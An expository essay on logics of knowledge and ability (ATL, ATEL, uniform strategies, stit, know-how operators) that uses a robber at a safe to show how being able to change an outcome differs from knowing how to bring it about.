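# Knowing How to Act as a Condition on Control: Agents Who Could Change an Outcome but Cannot Steer It

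## Changing an outcome and steering it

Knowing how to act is one proposed condition on having control. An outcome may depend on what an agent does even though she has no idea which of her acts leads to the outcome she wants. A stranger in front of a combination lock is in this position, as is someone with a hand on the switch of a machine she does not understand. Logicians, game theorists and philosophers have all studied whether such an agent controls the outcome. They use "agent" for anything that has a choice of acts, including companies and computer programs.

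### The banker and the robber

*Constructive Knowledge*, a 2007 article by Jamroga and Ågotnes on the logic of ability, adapts an example from an earlier paper by the computer scientist Schobbens. A banker knows the code that opens a safe and changes it from time to time. A robber does not know the code. Anyone in the vault who types the right code opens the safe, but typing a wrong code closes the vault door and locks them inside.

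In the full story a code has five digits, so there are 100,000 of them. Jamroga and Ågotnes also give a version with only two codes. The banker sets the code to 0 or to 1 and walks away, and the robber then types one digit. In their version the robber at the safe can do nothing except type 0 or type 1. Give him a third act, leaving the vault, and the story can end in these ways:

| | Robber types 0 | Robber types 1 | Robber leaves |
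|---|---|---|---|
| **Code is 0** | Safe opens | Door jails the robber | Safe stays shut, robber goes free |
| **Code is 1** | Door jails the robber | Safe opens | Safe stays shut, robber goes free |

Suppose the code is 0. If the robber types 0, the safe opens, and if he types 1, he goes to jail. The banker is at lunch, the safe never jams and no guard comes by, so once the robber has decided to type, the outcome depends only on which digit he types. The same is true, with the digits swapped, if the code is 1.

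Yet he cannot guarantee an open safe. He does not know which row he is in, so he would need a column with "safe opens" in both rows, and there is no such column. Typing 0 opens the safe in the top row and jails him in the bottom row, and typing 1 does the reverse. Of the two things that can become of the safe, opening and staying shut, he can guarantee only that it stays shut, and he does so by leaving. (By typing either digit he can also guarantee that one of two things happens, an open safe or a spell in jail. This is not much use to a robber.)

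If the banker faces the same safe, his table has the same two rows and three columns, with the same entry in every cell. But he knows which row he is in, so he can open the safe whenever he likes. The difference between the two men is therefore not in the cells.

### States, strategies and influence

The rows of the table are *states*. A state is one way that everything relevant to the story may stand at a moment, for example "the code is 0 and the robber is in the vault". An *act* is something an agent can choose to do in a state, and the columns are the robber's three acts. An *outcome* is what follows from a state and the acts that all the agents choose in it. In the model of Jamroga and Ågotnes, a state and a full set of acts always lead to exactly one outcome, so the safe's behaviour involves no chance and the robber is uncertain only about which state he is in.

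An agent has *counterfactual influence* over an outcome if the outcome would have been different had she acted differently. We can check for it by comparing the cells in the row that is actually the case. If the code is 0 and the robber types 1, he has counterfactual influence over his going to jail, because typing 0 would have opened the safe. Each row of the table holds three different endings, so he has this influence in both rows, whichever act he picks. He would also have it with 100,000 codes, since every row of that longer table would have one entry that opens the safe and others that do not.

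The banker also has counterfactual influence. When the robber types 0 and the safe opens, it would have stayed shut if the banker had set the code to 1. Two agents can therefore both have counterfactual influence over one event, even if neither intended it.

To *enforce* an outcome is to act so that it comes about whatever the other agents do. Before the banker sets the code, the robber cannot enforce an open safe by resolving to type 0, because the banker may choose 1. Once the banker has set the code to 0 and left, typing 0 does enforce it, because nobody remains who could interfere. The definition contains no condition about knowledge. In the top row the robber has an act that enforces an open safe, and in the bottom row he has a different one. If control required only having an act that enforces the outcome in the current state, the robber would control the safe as fully as the banker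 does.

A *strategy* is a rule that says what an agent does in every state. With two states and three acts the robber has nine strategies, and exactly one of them opens the safe in both rows: type 0 if the code is 0, and type 1 if the code is 1. As a rule there is nothing wrong with it. The trouble is that the robber would have to learn the code in order to follow it. Three of the nine strategies prescribe the same act in both rows, and those three are simply the columns of the table. (Logicians call strategies of this sort uniform, and the next section takes them up.)

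### What the robber knows

The robber cannot follow the perfect rule because his two states are *indistinguishable*, meaning that he cannot tell which one he is in. The vault looks the same whatever the code is. Indistinguishability depends on the agent as well as the states, since the banker can tell the same two states apart. It is also symmetric, so if the robber cannot rule out the bottom row when he is in the top row, he cannot rule out the top row when he is in the bottom one.

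In models of this kind, an agent must have the same acts open to her in any two states that she cannot tell apart. Otherwise she could work out from her options which state she was in. If the robber's keypad had a 1 on it only when the code was 1, the robber could tell from the keys whether the code was 1. The table meets this condition because both rows have the same three acts.

An agent *knows* something in a given state if it is true in every state she cannot tell apart from that one, including the state itself. Rendsvig and Symons (2019), in *Epistemic Logic*, an encyclopedia entry on the logic of knowledge, illustrate this with Zoe, who can hear her yard but cannot see it. The hen in the yard is always clucking and the dog, if there is one, never barks, so Zoe cannot tell a yard with a hen and a dog from a yard with only a hen. She knows there is a hen, because both yards have one,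 but she does not know whether there is a dog, because only one yard does. Rendsvig and Symons trace the general approach to Jaakko Hintikka's 1962 book *Knowledge and Belief*, and the reading in terms of indistinguishable states at least as far back as a 1984 paper by Lehmann.

On this definition, the robber knows that the safe will stay shut if he leaves, because that is true in both rows. He knows that if he types, he will end up with either an open safe or a closed door. He also knows that one of the two digits opens the safe, since 0 does in the top row and 1 does in the bottom row. But he does not know that the code is 0, even when it is 0, and there is no digit that he knows opens the safe. Much of the literature on knowledge and ability concerns the difference between knowing that some digit opens the safe and knowing which digit does.

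The same gap opens up far from any safe. van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues (2015), in *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief*, describe a puzzle with a pack of seven cards. Alice and Betty hold three cards each, and Eve holds the last one. Alice and Betty want to learn each other's cards by speaking aloud in front of Eve, without Eve learning anything about their hands. If Alice could simply announce Eve's card, the job would be done: Betty could work out Alice's hand by elimination, and Eve would hear only what she could already see. Alice knows that there is such an announcement. But from where she sits Eve may hold any of four cards, and a different announcement is right in each case, so there is none that she knows to be the right one. (The rules of the puzzle allow the players to announce only what they know, so she may not guess. The puzzle does have a solution, by a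 less direct route.)

In this sense of knowledge, a robber with a strong hunch that the code is 0 does not know it unless he can exclude 1. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues, like most people who work with such models, also assume that agents reason perfectly, so an agent who knows some facts knows everything that follows from them. Real people do not reason this way, as the card puzzle shows. When applied to them, the definition leaves out both the robber who is nearly sure and the person who has all the information she needs but has not put it together.

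A table like this can represent ignorance about how the safe works as well as ignorance about the code. Suppose the robber suspects that someone has wired the keypad backwards, so that pressing 0 registers as 1. There are now four states, one for each combination of code and wiring. If he learns that the code is 0, he is no better off than before, because he should press 0 if the keypad is wired normally and 1 if it is wired backwards, and he doesn't know which it is. A fact about what an act does is part of the description of the state, like any other fact. An agent who does not know what her buttons do is therefore in the robber's position even if she knows everything else.

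### Where the question came from

The question took its present form in artificial intelligence research on planning. According to Moore (1985), in *A Formal Theory Of Knowledge and Action*, most of that research assumed that the planner had complete knowledge of its situation. Moore argued that a planner without complete knowledge must check that it has the information a plan requires, as well as that the plan is physically possible. It must also be able to reason about how to get the information it lacks. Moore (1977), in *Reasoning About Knowledge and Action*, had already combined a logic of knowledge with a logic of actions. According to course notes from the University at Buffalo (2003), the 1977 paper defines "can" so that an agent can bring about a result if there is an act that he knows will bring it about. By that definition, the banker can open the safe but the robber cannot.

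Moore's theory was about one agent and a plan. Other computer scientists developed logics for many agents with conflicting aims, which can express that a group has a strategy to enforce an outcome whatever everyone else does. Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman introduced the best known of these, alternating-time temporal logic, in 1997. It assumes that every agent can see the current state in full, so it cannot represent the robber's problem.

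van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2002), in *Tractable Multiagent Planning for Epistemic Goals*, added knowledge to it. They wanted a way to plan for goals that are themselves about knowledge, for instance that Alice should get Bob to know the combination of a safe. Their worked example has two trains that share a tunnel too narrow for both, where a train in the tunnel knows that the other is outside and a train elsewhere does not know where the other one is.

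A year later, in *Cooperation, Knowledge, and Time*, van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2003) took up Moore's topic directly. They credit him with probably the most influential treatment of knowledge preconditions, the information an agent must have to carry out a plan, and they look for a way to write such conditions down. Their first attempt requires an agent who can eventually bring about a result to know the relevant fact already. They find this too strong, since a person may be able to open a safe eventually without knowing the key today, as long as she knows it when the time comes. They also write down a condition that runs from knowledge to ability. If Bob knows the combination, he can open the safe for as long as the combination stays the same.

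The banker fits Bob's condition perfectly, but it does not cover a person who lacks the combination. The robber entered the literature as an example of such a person. Jamroga and Ågotnes use him as an objection to the logic of 2002 and 2003, in which any rule from states to acts counts as a strategy. The perfect rule for the safe is such a rule, so the logic implies that the robber is able to open the safe, though he does not seem to be.

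Several people have treated this as a technical fault and repaired it, but a better definition of "strategy" does not answer the older, less technical question of whether the robber controls the outcome. He has *uninformed influence*, meaning that he has counterfactual influence over the safe but lacks *know-how*, which is having a single plan that one knows will work. Suppose that he types 0 on a guess, and the safe opens. Everything that happened to the safe after the banker left happened because of him, and he got what he wanted. One view is that he controlled the outcome without knowing it. Another is that he had a lesser grade of control than the banker, but this view needs an account of how the grades work and how much a hint about the code would add. A third is that he had no control over whether the safe opened and only pressed the key.

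## Plans that an uninformed agent can carry out

The banker and the robber each have an act that opens the safe, so a logic that distinguishes them must consider more than what their acts can enforce. Logicians worked out what else is needed by starting with a logic that did not represent knowledge and revising its definition of ability whenever it overstated what someone like the robber could do.

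### The ability operator

In alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), the formula ⟨⟨a⟩⟩φ means that agent a has a strategy that enforces φ. The brackets can also hold a group of agents. If they are empty, the formula means that φ will come about no matter what anyone does.

The exact definition uses paths. A path is an endless sequence of states, each of which follows from the one before it through some combination of acts. If a starts in state q and follows strategy s, the other agents may still act in various ways, so there are usually several paths that events could take. Write out(q, s) for the set of all of them. In the version that Jamroga and Ågotnes use, the conditions for a single agent are:

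- ⟨⟨a⟩⟩ next φ is true in q exactly if a has a strategy s such that φ is true in the second state of every path in out(q, s).
- ⟨⟨a⟩⟩ eventually φ is true in q exactly if a has a strategy s such that every path in out(q, s) reaches a state where φ is true.

The agent fixes s first, and s then has to cope with everything the others might do.

The two-code safe can be modelled with five states. At the *start*, the banker is about to set the code and the robber is waiting. In *code 0* and *code 1*, the robber is at the keypad, and he cannot leave in this version. The final states are *open* and *jail*. If the robber can read the code over the banker's shoulder, ATL correctly makes "⟨⟨robber⟩⟩ eventually open" true at the start, because he can wait, then type 0 in code 0 and 1 in code 1.

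### What went wrong in ATEL

Van der Hoek and Wooldridge extended ATL to alternating-time temporal epistemic logic (ATEL). They added formulas of the form Kφ, meaning "the agent knows φ", and specified in each model which states each agent cannot tell apart. They did not change the definition of ⟨⟨a⟩⟩.

If the robber can no longer see the keypad, code 0 and code 1 look the same to him. But the conditions for ⟨⟨a⟩⟩ do not mention indistinguishable states. "Type whatever the code is" is still a function from states to acts and leads to the open safe on every path, so "⟨⟨robber⟩⟩ eventually open" is still true at the start. Putting a K in front does not fix this. The robber knows exactly which state he is in at the start, and the formula is true there, so "K⟨⟨robber⟩⟩ eventually open" is also true, which in ATEL means that he knows he can open the safe even though he does not know the code.

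Herzig and Troquard (2006), in *Knowing How to Play*, give a second example. A blind man is in a room with a lamp and does not know whether it is on. He can flip the switch or do nothing. In ATEL it is true that he knows he has an act that ensures the lamp is on a moment later. They trace this to a strategy that prescribes different acts in states the man cannot tell apart.

But the two examples go wrong in different ways. The formula about the robber at the start is false on any ordinary understanding of "can". The formula about the blind man can be read as true, since flipping the switch lights the lamp if it is off, and doing nothing keeps it lit if it is on. He can work this out, so he knows that one of his two acts would leave the lamp on. He does not know which one, and ATEL has no formula for knowing which. The robber's case calls for a change in what counts as a strategy, and the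 blind man's for a new way of combining strategies with knowledge.

### Uniform strategies

A strategy s is *uniform* for an agent if s(q) and s(q′) are the same act whenever the agent cannot tell q from q′. Game theorists had long defined strategies this way for games where players do not see everything, assigning an act to each set of states that look alike to the player. Jamroga proposed in 2003 that the ability operator be restricted to uniform strategies. According to Jamroga and Ågotnes, most later logics for uninformed agents include this restriction.

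This gives the right result for the robber at the start. He can plan to wait and then type 0, or to wait and then type 1, but either plan fails if the banker chooses the other code. So no uniform strategy opens the safe on every path, and the formula is false.

Requiring a uniform strategy does not solve the case of the robber at the keypad. In the five-digit version, suppose the banker sets the code to 23087 and leaves. "Type 23087, whatever the state" is a uniform strategy that anyone can carry out, and it opens the safe from the actual state. The robber knows that some such strategy exists, but he doesn't know which one it is.

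### Four levels of ability

Jamroga and Ågotnes, drawing on earlier work by Jamroga and van der Hoek, therefore distinguish four levels of ability, from weakest to strongest:

- The agent may happen to act in such a way that he enforces the goal, although there may be no uniform strategy that describes what he does.
- The agent has a uniform strategy that enforces the goal, but he may not know about it.
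- The agent knows that he has such a strategy. Logicians call this knowing a strategy *de dicto*.
- The agent knows which strategy it is. Logicians call this knowing a strategy *de re*, and it is the same as know-how.

Each level implies every level above it in the list and none below it. The story of the safe is enough to show this with one added case, in which the robber suspects that the banker has cut the power to the keypad, though the keypad works.

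| | Might happen to open the safe | Has a uniform strategy for it | Knows that he has one | Knows which one it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Robber, before the banker sets the code** | Yes | No | No | No |
| **Robber at a keypad that may be dead** | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| **Robber at a keypad he knows to work** | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Banker, after setting the code** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

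Suppose the keypad may be dead, but the power is in fact on and the code is 0. Then "always type 0" would open the safe. But the robber cannot rule out that the power is off and no digit works, so he does not know that he has a winning strategy. Once he is sure that the power is on, he knows that he has one, but he still does not know which digit to type.

The first and third rows of the table describe the robber a moment apart. At the start he has no uniform strategy for opening the safe. A moment later the banker has chosen a code, and the robber has such a strategy whichever code it is. So, oddly, at the start "⟨⟨robber⟩⟩ eventually open" is false but "⟨⟨nobody⟩⟩ next ⟨⟨robber⟩⟩ eventually open" is true. The robber also knows at the start that in a moment he will know that he has a winning strategy. As Jamroga and Ågotnes put it, he can simply wait and will "magically" get one.

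He learns nothing while he waits, since the keypad looks the same with either code. The difference comes from the order of the choices. At the start he needs one digit that is right for both codes, and there is none. After the banker has chosen, the definition requires only that some digit be right for the actual code, and one always is. Jamroga and Ågotnes take the example as a warning about the two middle levels. Know-how gives a more sensible result, because the robber lacks it both before and after the banker's choice.

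A law of ATL also fails for the same reason. Under this law, an agent can stay out of jail forever exactly if he is out now and can make sure that he will be able to stay out forever from the next moment on. With uniform strategies, the robber at the start is a counterexample. He is free, and in the next state he will have a strategy that keeps him free, which is to type whichever digit is right, but he has no such strategy at the start.

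If the goal is only one step away, the two lowest levels are the same. Suppose typing 0 would open the safe from the actual state. Then "type 0 in every state" is a uniform strategy that also opens it, because only the first act matters. A rule that varies between states the agent cannot tell apart has an advantage only if following it could lead to more than one of them.

For one-step goals the other distinctions also become very plain. Jamroga and Ågotnes describe a logic called ATEL-A, due to Ågotnes, in which formulas can contain the names of particular acts. Applied to the robber at the keypad, the levels come to this:

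- He has a winning act: typing 0 opens the safe, or typing 1 opens the safe.
- He knows that he has one: K(typing 0 opens the safe, or typing 1 opens the safe).
- He has know-how: K(typing 0 opens the safe), or K(typing 1 opens the safe).

The robber satisfies the formula with "or" inside the brackets and fails the one with "or" outside them.

### Judging a plan from the actual state or from every possible one

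In 2004, Schobbens built know-how into the ability operator. His logic, ATL_ir, is ATL with imperfect information and imperfect recall. A capital I or R marks perfect information or perfect recall. Recall is how much of the past an agent can use, and is separate from information. For one agent, ⟨⟨a⟩⟩φ is true in q exactly if a has a uniform strategy s that brings about φ on every path when followed from any state q′ that a cannot tell from q. The robber at the keypad fails this test with either digit.

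Jamroga, Knapik and Kurpiewski (2017), in *Fixpoint Approximation of Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information*, call this *subjective* ability. *Objective* ability also requires a uniform strategy, but the strategy need only succeed from q itself. The robber at the keypad has the objective but not the subjective ability to open the safe. If an agent can tell q from every other state, the two definitions give the same result for her at q, at least when the goal is not itself about anyone's abilities.

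Jamroga and colleagues prefer the subjective definition, partly because it is more standard and partly because it is the one that matters to somebody playing a game. A bridge player wants a line of play that wins against every hand her opponents might hold. Objective ability interests a spectator who has seen all the cards and wants to know whether some line would win against the opponents' actual hands. Similarly, a locksmith who knows the code can truly say that the robber only needs to type 0. ATL with perfect information counts agents as able in even more cases. Jamroga and colleagues describe it as what agents might manage "if allowed to make lucky guesses along the way".

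They also describe a way to convert the subjective test into the objective one, which explains why the robber can come to pass the objective test just by waiting. The method adds a new opening state before the actual one and lets a dummy agent choose which of the look-alike states comes next. The banker already plays this role. To pass the objective test at the start, the robber needs one plan that works for both codes, which is also what the subjective test requires at the keypad. The two tests therefore agree at the start and differ only after the banker has chosen a code.

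Subjective ability is demanding, but an agent can have it without knowing which state she is in. In an example from Jamroga and colleagues, a voter chooses one of two candidates. On leaving the polling station, she may give a coercer proof of how she voted, such as a photograph of the ballot, or refuse. The coercer then decides whether to punish her. If she refuses, he does not know how she voted. He can still ensure that she either votes for his candidate or is punished, by punishing her unless he sees proof that she obeyed. This rule is uniform, and it works however she voted. The coercer's missing information does not stop him from achieving his goal, whereas the robber's one gap stops him from ensuring any result with the keypad except losing.

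### Constructive knowledge

ATL_ir has a single operator for know-how and cannot express that an agent has a strategy without knowing which one. Jamroga and Ågotnes wanted to build all the levels from separate operators for ability and knowledge. The obvious combination, K⟨⟨a⟩⟩φ, means only that the agent knows that a strategy exists. It is true when ⟨⟨a⟩⟩φ holds in every state that the agent cannot tell apart from the actual one, even if a different strategy works in each.

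Jamroga and Ågotnes evaluate formulas at sets of states instead of single states. The formula ⟨⟨a⟩⟩φ is true at a set Q exactly if one uniform strategy brings about φ from every state in Q. They also add a second knowledge operator, written here as K⁺. To evaluate K⁺φ in a state q, one collects all the states that the agent cannot tell from q and evaluates φ once, at the whole set. So K⟨⟨a⟩⟩φ allows a different strategy for each of these states, while K⁺⟨⟨a⟩⟩φ requires a single strategy that works from all of them. They call the knowledge that K⁺ expresses *constructive*, after constructive mathematics, in which a proof that something exists must show how to find it.

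The other running example, a card game between two robots, shows that K and K⁺ can differ for an agent with an excellent hand. Each robot gets one card from a pack of an ace, a king and a queen, and the third card is left over. Normally the ace beats both other cards and the king beats the queen. Robot A may swap its card for the one left over, and at the same moment robot B may change the rules so that the queen beats the ace. Suppose A holds the ace.

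If A holds the ace and B holds the king, A wins by keeping the ace, which beats a king under either set of rules, and loses by swapping it for the queen. If B holds the queen, keeping the ace is risky because B may change the rules, but swapping it for the king guarantees a win. A therefore knows that it has a winning act whatever B holds, but it doesn't know which act wins because it cannot see B's card. So "K⟨⟨A⟩⟩ next win" is true and "K⁺⟨⟨A⟩⟩ next win" is false.

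Unlike ordinary knowledge, the new operator K⁺ allows an agent to "constructively know" a falsehood. For example, the formula "it is not the case that ⟨⟨robber⟩⟩ next open" is false in code 0 taken alone, because typing 0 opens the safe. But the formula is true at the set containing both code states, because no single strategy opens the safe from both. So K⁺ of the formula is true in code 0. Jamroga and Ågotnes restore the principle that whatever is known is true by restricting the language so that a negation may not directly follow K⁺. Herzig and Troquard, who discussed an early form of the proposal, considered its unusual negation a drawback of an otherwise interesting solution.

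ATEL cannot express know-how. To prove this, Jamroga and Ågotnes construct a model with one agent and four states. In each state, one of her two acts wins and the other loses. She cannot tell the first two states apart, but the same act wins in both, so she knows how to win there. She also cannot tell the other two apart, and because a different act wins in each, she does not know how to win there. Yet every ATEL formula that is true in one of the four states is true in all of them, because the truth of ATEL formulas depends on which results she can enforce from each state, not on which act enforces them.

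The proof relies on the same act being available in two different states. ATL automatically allows this because its acts have names. Philosophers of action developed a logic in which acts have no names.

### Seeing to it that

The logic of "seeing to it that", or *stit*, goes back to work by Nuel Belnap, Michael Perloff and Ming Xu. It represents time as a tree of moments that branches towards the future. A *history* is one complete path through the tree, and at most moments many histories are still open. An act is the set of open histories in which the agent performs it. The formula [a stit]φ is true at a moment, on a given history, if a's act on that history guarantees φ, meaning that φ is true on every history in the act. The symbol ◇ means "on some history that is still open". In 1995 Horty and Belnap proposed ◇[a stit]φ, "it is possible for a to see to it that φ", as the formula for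 ability.

Under this formula, a poor darts player who hits the bull's-eye by accident was not able to see to it, because he had no throw that guaranteed it. But someone who could succeed only by a lucky guess can still count as able. In *Doing Without Action Types*, Duijf, Broersen and colleagues (2021) consider somebody who has to pick the queen of diamonds from a full pack lying face down. One of her 52 possible picks guarantees success, so ◇[a stit]φ is true. They say that she has *causal ability* but lacks *epistemic ability*, because she does not know which pick it is.

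A formula for epistemic ability needs the knowledge operator K, which can go in two places. K◇[a stit]φ means that agent a knows it is possible for her to see to it that φ. ◇K[a stit]φ means that it is possible for her to know that she is seeing to it that φ. *Action Types in Stit Semantics* (Horty and Pacuit 2017) rejects both, using an example in which one player puts a coin on the table, heads up or tails up, and agent a bets on which it is. In one version agent a can see the coin, and in the other it is covered. She can make sure of winning only if she can see it.

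K◇[a stit]win does not distinguish the two versions. It is true in both, because one of the two bets wins however the coin lies, and a knows this. More surprisingly, ◇K[a stit]win is false in both. In Horty and Pacuit's models, an agent cannot tell apart the different histories through a single moment, so before she bets, the history where she bets heads and the history where she bets tails look the same to her. Even when she can see the coin, there is no history on which she knows that she is seeing to it that she wins, because as far as she knows she may be making the wrong bet.

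Horty and Pacuit concluded that stit needs *action types*. An action token is a particular person's act at a particular moment. Betting heads when the coin lies heads up and betting heads when it lies tails up are two tokens, because they belong to different moments and consist of different histories. But they are of the same type, and an agent must know which type wins. Horty and Pacuit label each token with its type and add a new operator. [a kstit]φ is true if the type of act that a performs guarantees φ at every moment that she cannot tell from the present one. Epistemic ability is then ◇[a kstit]φ. If φ is that she wins the bet, this formula is true when she can see the coin and false when it is covered. The definition is recognisably the same as Schobbens's condition for a single act.

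### Do the types have to be there?

In *Formalising Oughts and Practical Knowledge without Resorting to Action Types*, Broersen and Ramírez Abarca (2018) already argued that one can solve such puzzles without action types. Duijf and colleagues argued for this more generally. They object to assuming that an agent never distinguishes between histories through the same moment, because this implies that nobody knows anything about the act she is performing. A person betting heads normally knows that she isn't betting tails.

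So they drop the assumption and change which points in the tree the agent can tell apart. Two points now look the same to a only if they did before and a performs the same type of act at both. On the revised model, K[a stit]φ means that a *knowingly* sees to it that φ. (Broersen's example of doing something unknowingly is sending an email, which brings about many things we are unaware of.) If she can see the coin, there is a history on which she bets correctly and knows that she is making herself win, but there is no such history if the coin is covered. The formula ◇K[a stit]φ, which Horty and Pacuit had rejected, now gives the right results.

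| | Coin in view | Coin covered |
|---|---|---|
| **◇[a stit]win** | True | True |
| **K◇[a stit]win** | True | True |
| **◇K[a stit]win, in the models of Horty and Pacuit** | False | False |
| **◇[a kstit]win** | True | False |
| **◇K[a stit]win, in the models of Duijf and colleagues** | True | False |

The agreement between the last two rows extends beyond coins. Duijf and colleagues prove that for any model with types that meets Horty and Pacuit's conditions, [a kstit]φ is true at a point if and only if K[a stit]φ is true at the same point of the redrawn model, provided φ contains no knowledge operators.

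Part of the dispute is about timing. Economists distinguish what an agent knows before she chooses from what she knows while acting on her choice. Horty and Pacuit had in mind an agent who is still deliberating, and their assumption is reasonable for her. Duijf and colleagues model an agent who is already acting. They can also recover what she knew before choosing, as what she knows to be settled whichever way she acts.

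It is less clear whether they have done without types. No types appear in the finished model, but one has to know which bets are of the same type in order to draw it. Otherwise nothing would determine that, when the coin is covered, betting heads looks the same to agent a whether the coin lies heads up or tails up. Herzig and Troquard, who were the first to put knowledge into stit in this way, defined their version of indistinguishability as holding between points where the agent makes the same type of choice. They explained that two acts are of the same type if, for example, they involve the same bodily movement, so turning a light on and turning it off at the same switch count as one type. They acknowledged that this definition was intuitive and did not develop it further. A logician can put the information about types in the labels or in the lines of indistinguishability, but she needs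 it in either case.

The redrawn models are more flexible, though, and Duijf and colleagues point to two cases that the typed models rule out. One is an agent who knows something about what others are doing at the same moment. Game theorists usually assume knowledge of this sort when they let players count on one another not to do anything ridiculous. The other is an agent who does not know which acts are open to her. Horty and Pacuit exclude her too, because they give an agent the same types of act in any two situations that she cannot tell apart. Duijf and colleagues do not claim to have solved this second case, and they regard it as open whether ◇K[a stit]φ is still the right formula for ability once an agent can be mistaken about her options.

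### Know-how with an operator of its own

Another option is not to define know-how in terms of other operators. According to *Uncertainty-Based Knowing How Logic* (2023), critics have objected that simply combining knowing-that and ability does not give a natural notion of knowing how. One response was a framework with a separate know-how operator that takes two formulas. The arrows in its models represent the actions available to an agent, not her inability to tell states apart.

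Naumov and Tao kept indistinguishability and used three operators: K for knowledge, S for having an act that guarantees a result, and H for knowing how to achieve it. Hφ is true in a state exactly if a single act leads to φ from every state the agent cannot tell from the actual one. *Ability and knowledge* (Kuncová, Broersen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the three operators with an example. A hacker has broken into Alice's cloud account, and to get it back she must sign in from her trusted device. She does not remember whether that is her laptop or her remote desktop computer, and using the wrong one will lock her out permanently. Alice is in the same position as the robber at the keypad. If q is "Alice regains her account", then Sq and KSq are true, but Hq is false.

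Her colleague Brox has the same problem, except that he knows his trusted device is the laptop. His wifi card sometimes malfunctions, and when it does, signing in from the remote desktop may succeed or fail. He cannot tell whether the card is working at the moment, but the laptop gets him in either way, so Hq is true of him. Unlike the safe example, this one includes an act that can have more than one possible result in a single state. Naumov and Tao's models allow this, and in them an act guarantees q only if every possible result includes q.

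Kuncová and colleagues compare these models with the typed stit models of Horty and Pacuit. They show how to translate any model of Naumov and Tao's kind into a typed stit model, and any formula of the first language into a formula of the second, so that true formulas stay true. Know-how becomes epistemic ability, and S becomes causal ability. Two groups with different aims, one from computer science and one from philosophy, had defined the same thing, which is fairly good evidence that the condition "one act that works in every state she considers possible" is not a by-product of either group's notation.

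The translation goes in only one direction. Kuncová and colleagues also show that their stit language, which they enlarged with operators for groups and for the next moment, can express more than the language of K, S and H, so they recommend stit as the standard logic of agency and responsibility. That recommendation depends partly on their choice to compare an enlarged language with a small one. They expect the result to extend to the models of ATEL, but they have proved it only for abilities that take a single act.

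## Finding out on the way: memory, learning and the cost of search

An agent who has time for several acts can know how to reach her goal even if she starts without the information she needs, because she may get it from one of those acts. Moore already required a planner to reason about how to get missing information, and a small addition to the safe example shows how such a plan works.

### Look, then type

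Suppose that a display beside the keypad shows the current code, but a cover hides it. The robber can now lift the cover, which takes him one step. The model gains two states, "cover up, code 0" and "cover up, code 1", and he can tell them apart because he can read the display. Consider this strategy:

- If the cover is down, lift it.
- If the cover is up and the display shows 0, type 0.
- If the cover is up and the display shows 1, type 1.

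The strategy is uniform, since it prescribes lifting the cover in both of the states he cannot tell apart, and it opens the safe whichever code the banker chose. The robber therefore has know-how for "eventually open" from the moment he reaches the keypad, although he does not yet know any digit of the code. A robber who waits for the banker to choose a code gains a winning strategy but cannot identify it, whereas the robber who lifts the cover learns the code.

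Using the display takes him one step. If a guard will walk in after his next act, he has no time for it and must again choose blindly between two digits. So whether he knows how to open the safe depends on how long he has.

He also has to know how to look. If one cover is over the display and another is over an alarm, and he cannot tell which is which, he faces the same problem in choosing a cover.

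### Remembering and reacting

Trial and error is another way of finding out. In the original story it is a bad one because a wrong code sends the robber to jail. Suppose instead that a wrong code has no effect, and the keypad looks exactly as it did before. Most people would say that he can open this safe, since he can try the codes in order. If the codes have five digits, he may need 100,000 attempts, which would take just under six days at five seconds each.

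Whether the logic agrees depends on what he can remember. Malvone (2023), in *The Impact of Strategies and Information in Model Checking for Multi-Agent Systems*, describes the two standard kinds of strategy. A *memoryless* strategy picks an act based on the current state alone, while a strategy with memory picks it based on the whole history, the sequence of states so far. A strategy with memory is uniform if it prescribes the same act after any two histories that look the same to the agent, which requires that they have the same length and that he cannot tell them apart at any stage.

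A memoryless robber has no uniform strategy that is sure to open the forgiving safe. The vault looks the same before and after a failed attempt, so he must type the same digit every time, and that digit is wrong for one of the two codes. A robber with memory can type 0 first and 1 second. He learns nothing new from the keypad, but he can tell histories of different lengths apart, so he always knows how many attempts he has made and therefore which digit to type next.

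Memory makes no such difference to an agent who sees the whole state. Malvone notes that in ATL with perfect information, strategies with and without memory give the same abilities. The current state already contains everything that bears on what can happen next, so the agent doesn't need to remember the past.

There is also no sharp line between remembering something and seeing a record of it. If the robber scratches the wall after each attempt, the scratches are part of the state, and a memoryless strategy can depend on them. In *Model Checking Strategic Abilities in Information-sharing Systems*, Belardinelli, Boureanu and colleagues (2022) observe that one could analyse their example, a fraud against an identification protocol, with memoryless strategies, but only by writing the agents' memory into the model by hand.

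### An agent who knows that she will be confused

In *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) needed a definition of know-how for a theorem about blame. They found that a natural definition fails for a forgetful agent who can foresee her own confusion.

Their example is a diagram with one agent, who has the same three acts at every node. At node u4 she knows exactly where she is. One of her acts takes her to u6, which she cannot tell apart from another node, u5. At u6 there is no act she knows to be right. But every act at u6 takes her to u7, where she again knows where she is and which act brings about the outcome she wants.

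A traveller at a bus station can be in much the same position. One bus makes three stops, all in her home town, and another makes three stops, all elsewhere. She can read the signs at the station, but the buses look alike inside, and she knows that she will doze off and wake up not knowing which one she boarded. After she wakes, she does not know whether any of the stops is in her town. Once she is standing in a familiar street, she can walk home.

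It seems clear that she knows, at the station, how to get home. She should board the bus for her town and get off wherever she likes.

Now try to calculate this step by step. Start from the goal and work backwards, collecting the places from which she knows how to get home:

1. Home is in the collection.
2. A place joins the collection if some act leads only into the collection, both from that place and from every place that she cannot tell from it.

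The familiar streets join the collection, because she recognises them and can walk home from there. The right bus does not join, because whichever stop she picks, getting off there would take her to her own town from one bus and to a strange town from the other. The station stays out too, because boarding the right bus does not lead into the collection. By this calculation, the traveller at the station does not know how to get home.

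The error lies in requiring her to know what to do on the bus. She won't know, but at the station she can already work out that it will not matter. Naumov and Tao therefore add a clause:

3. A place also joins the collection if every act open to her there leads only into the collection.

The right bus now qualifies under clause 3 and the station under clause 2. Since the clauses apply repeatedly, the definition can handle several spells of confusion. The agent knows how to succeed from u1, an earlier node in the diagram, by confusing herself twice.

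Naumov and Tao concede that an agent with perfect recall would never get into this position. If she remembers which act she chose at u4, she can tell u5 from u6, and clauses 1 and 2 seem enough. They keep the third clause because some procedures require people to forget, as when a judge instructs a jury to disregard testimony or a hiring committee has to ignore anything not in the application.

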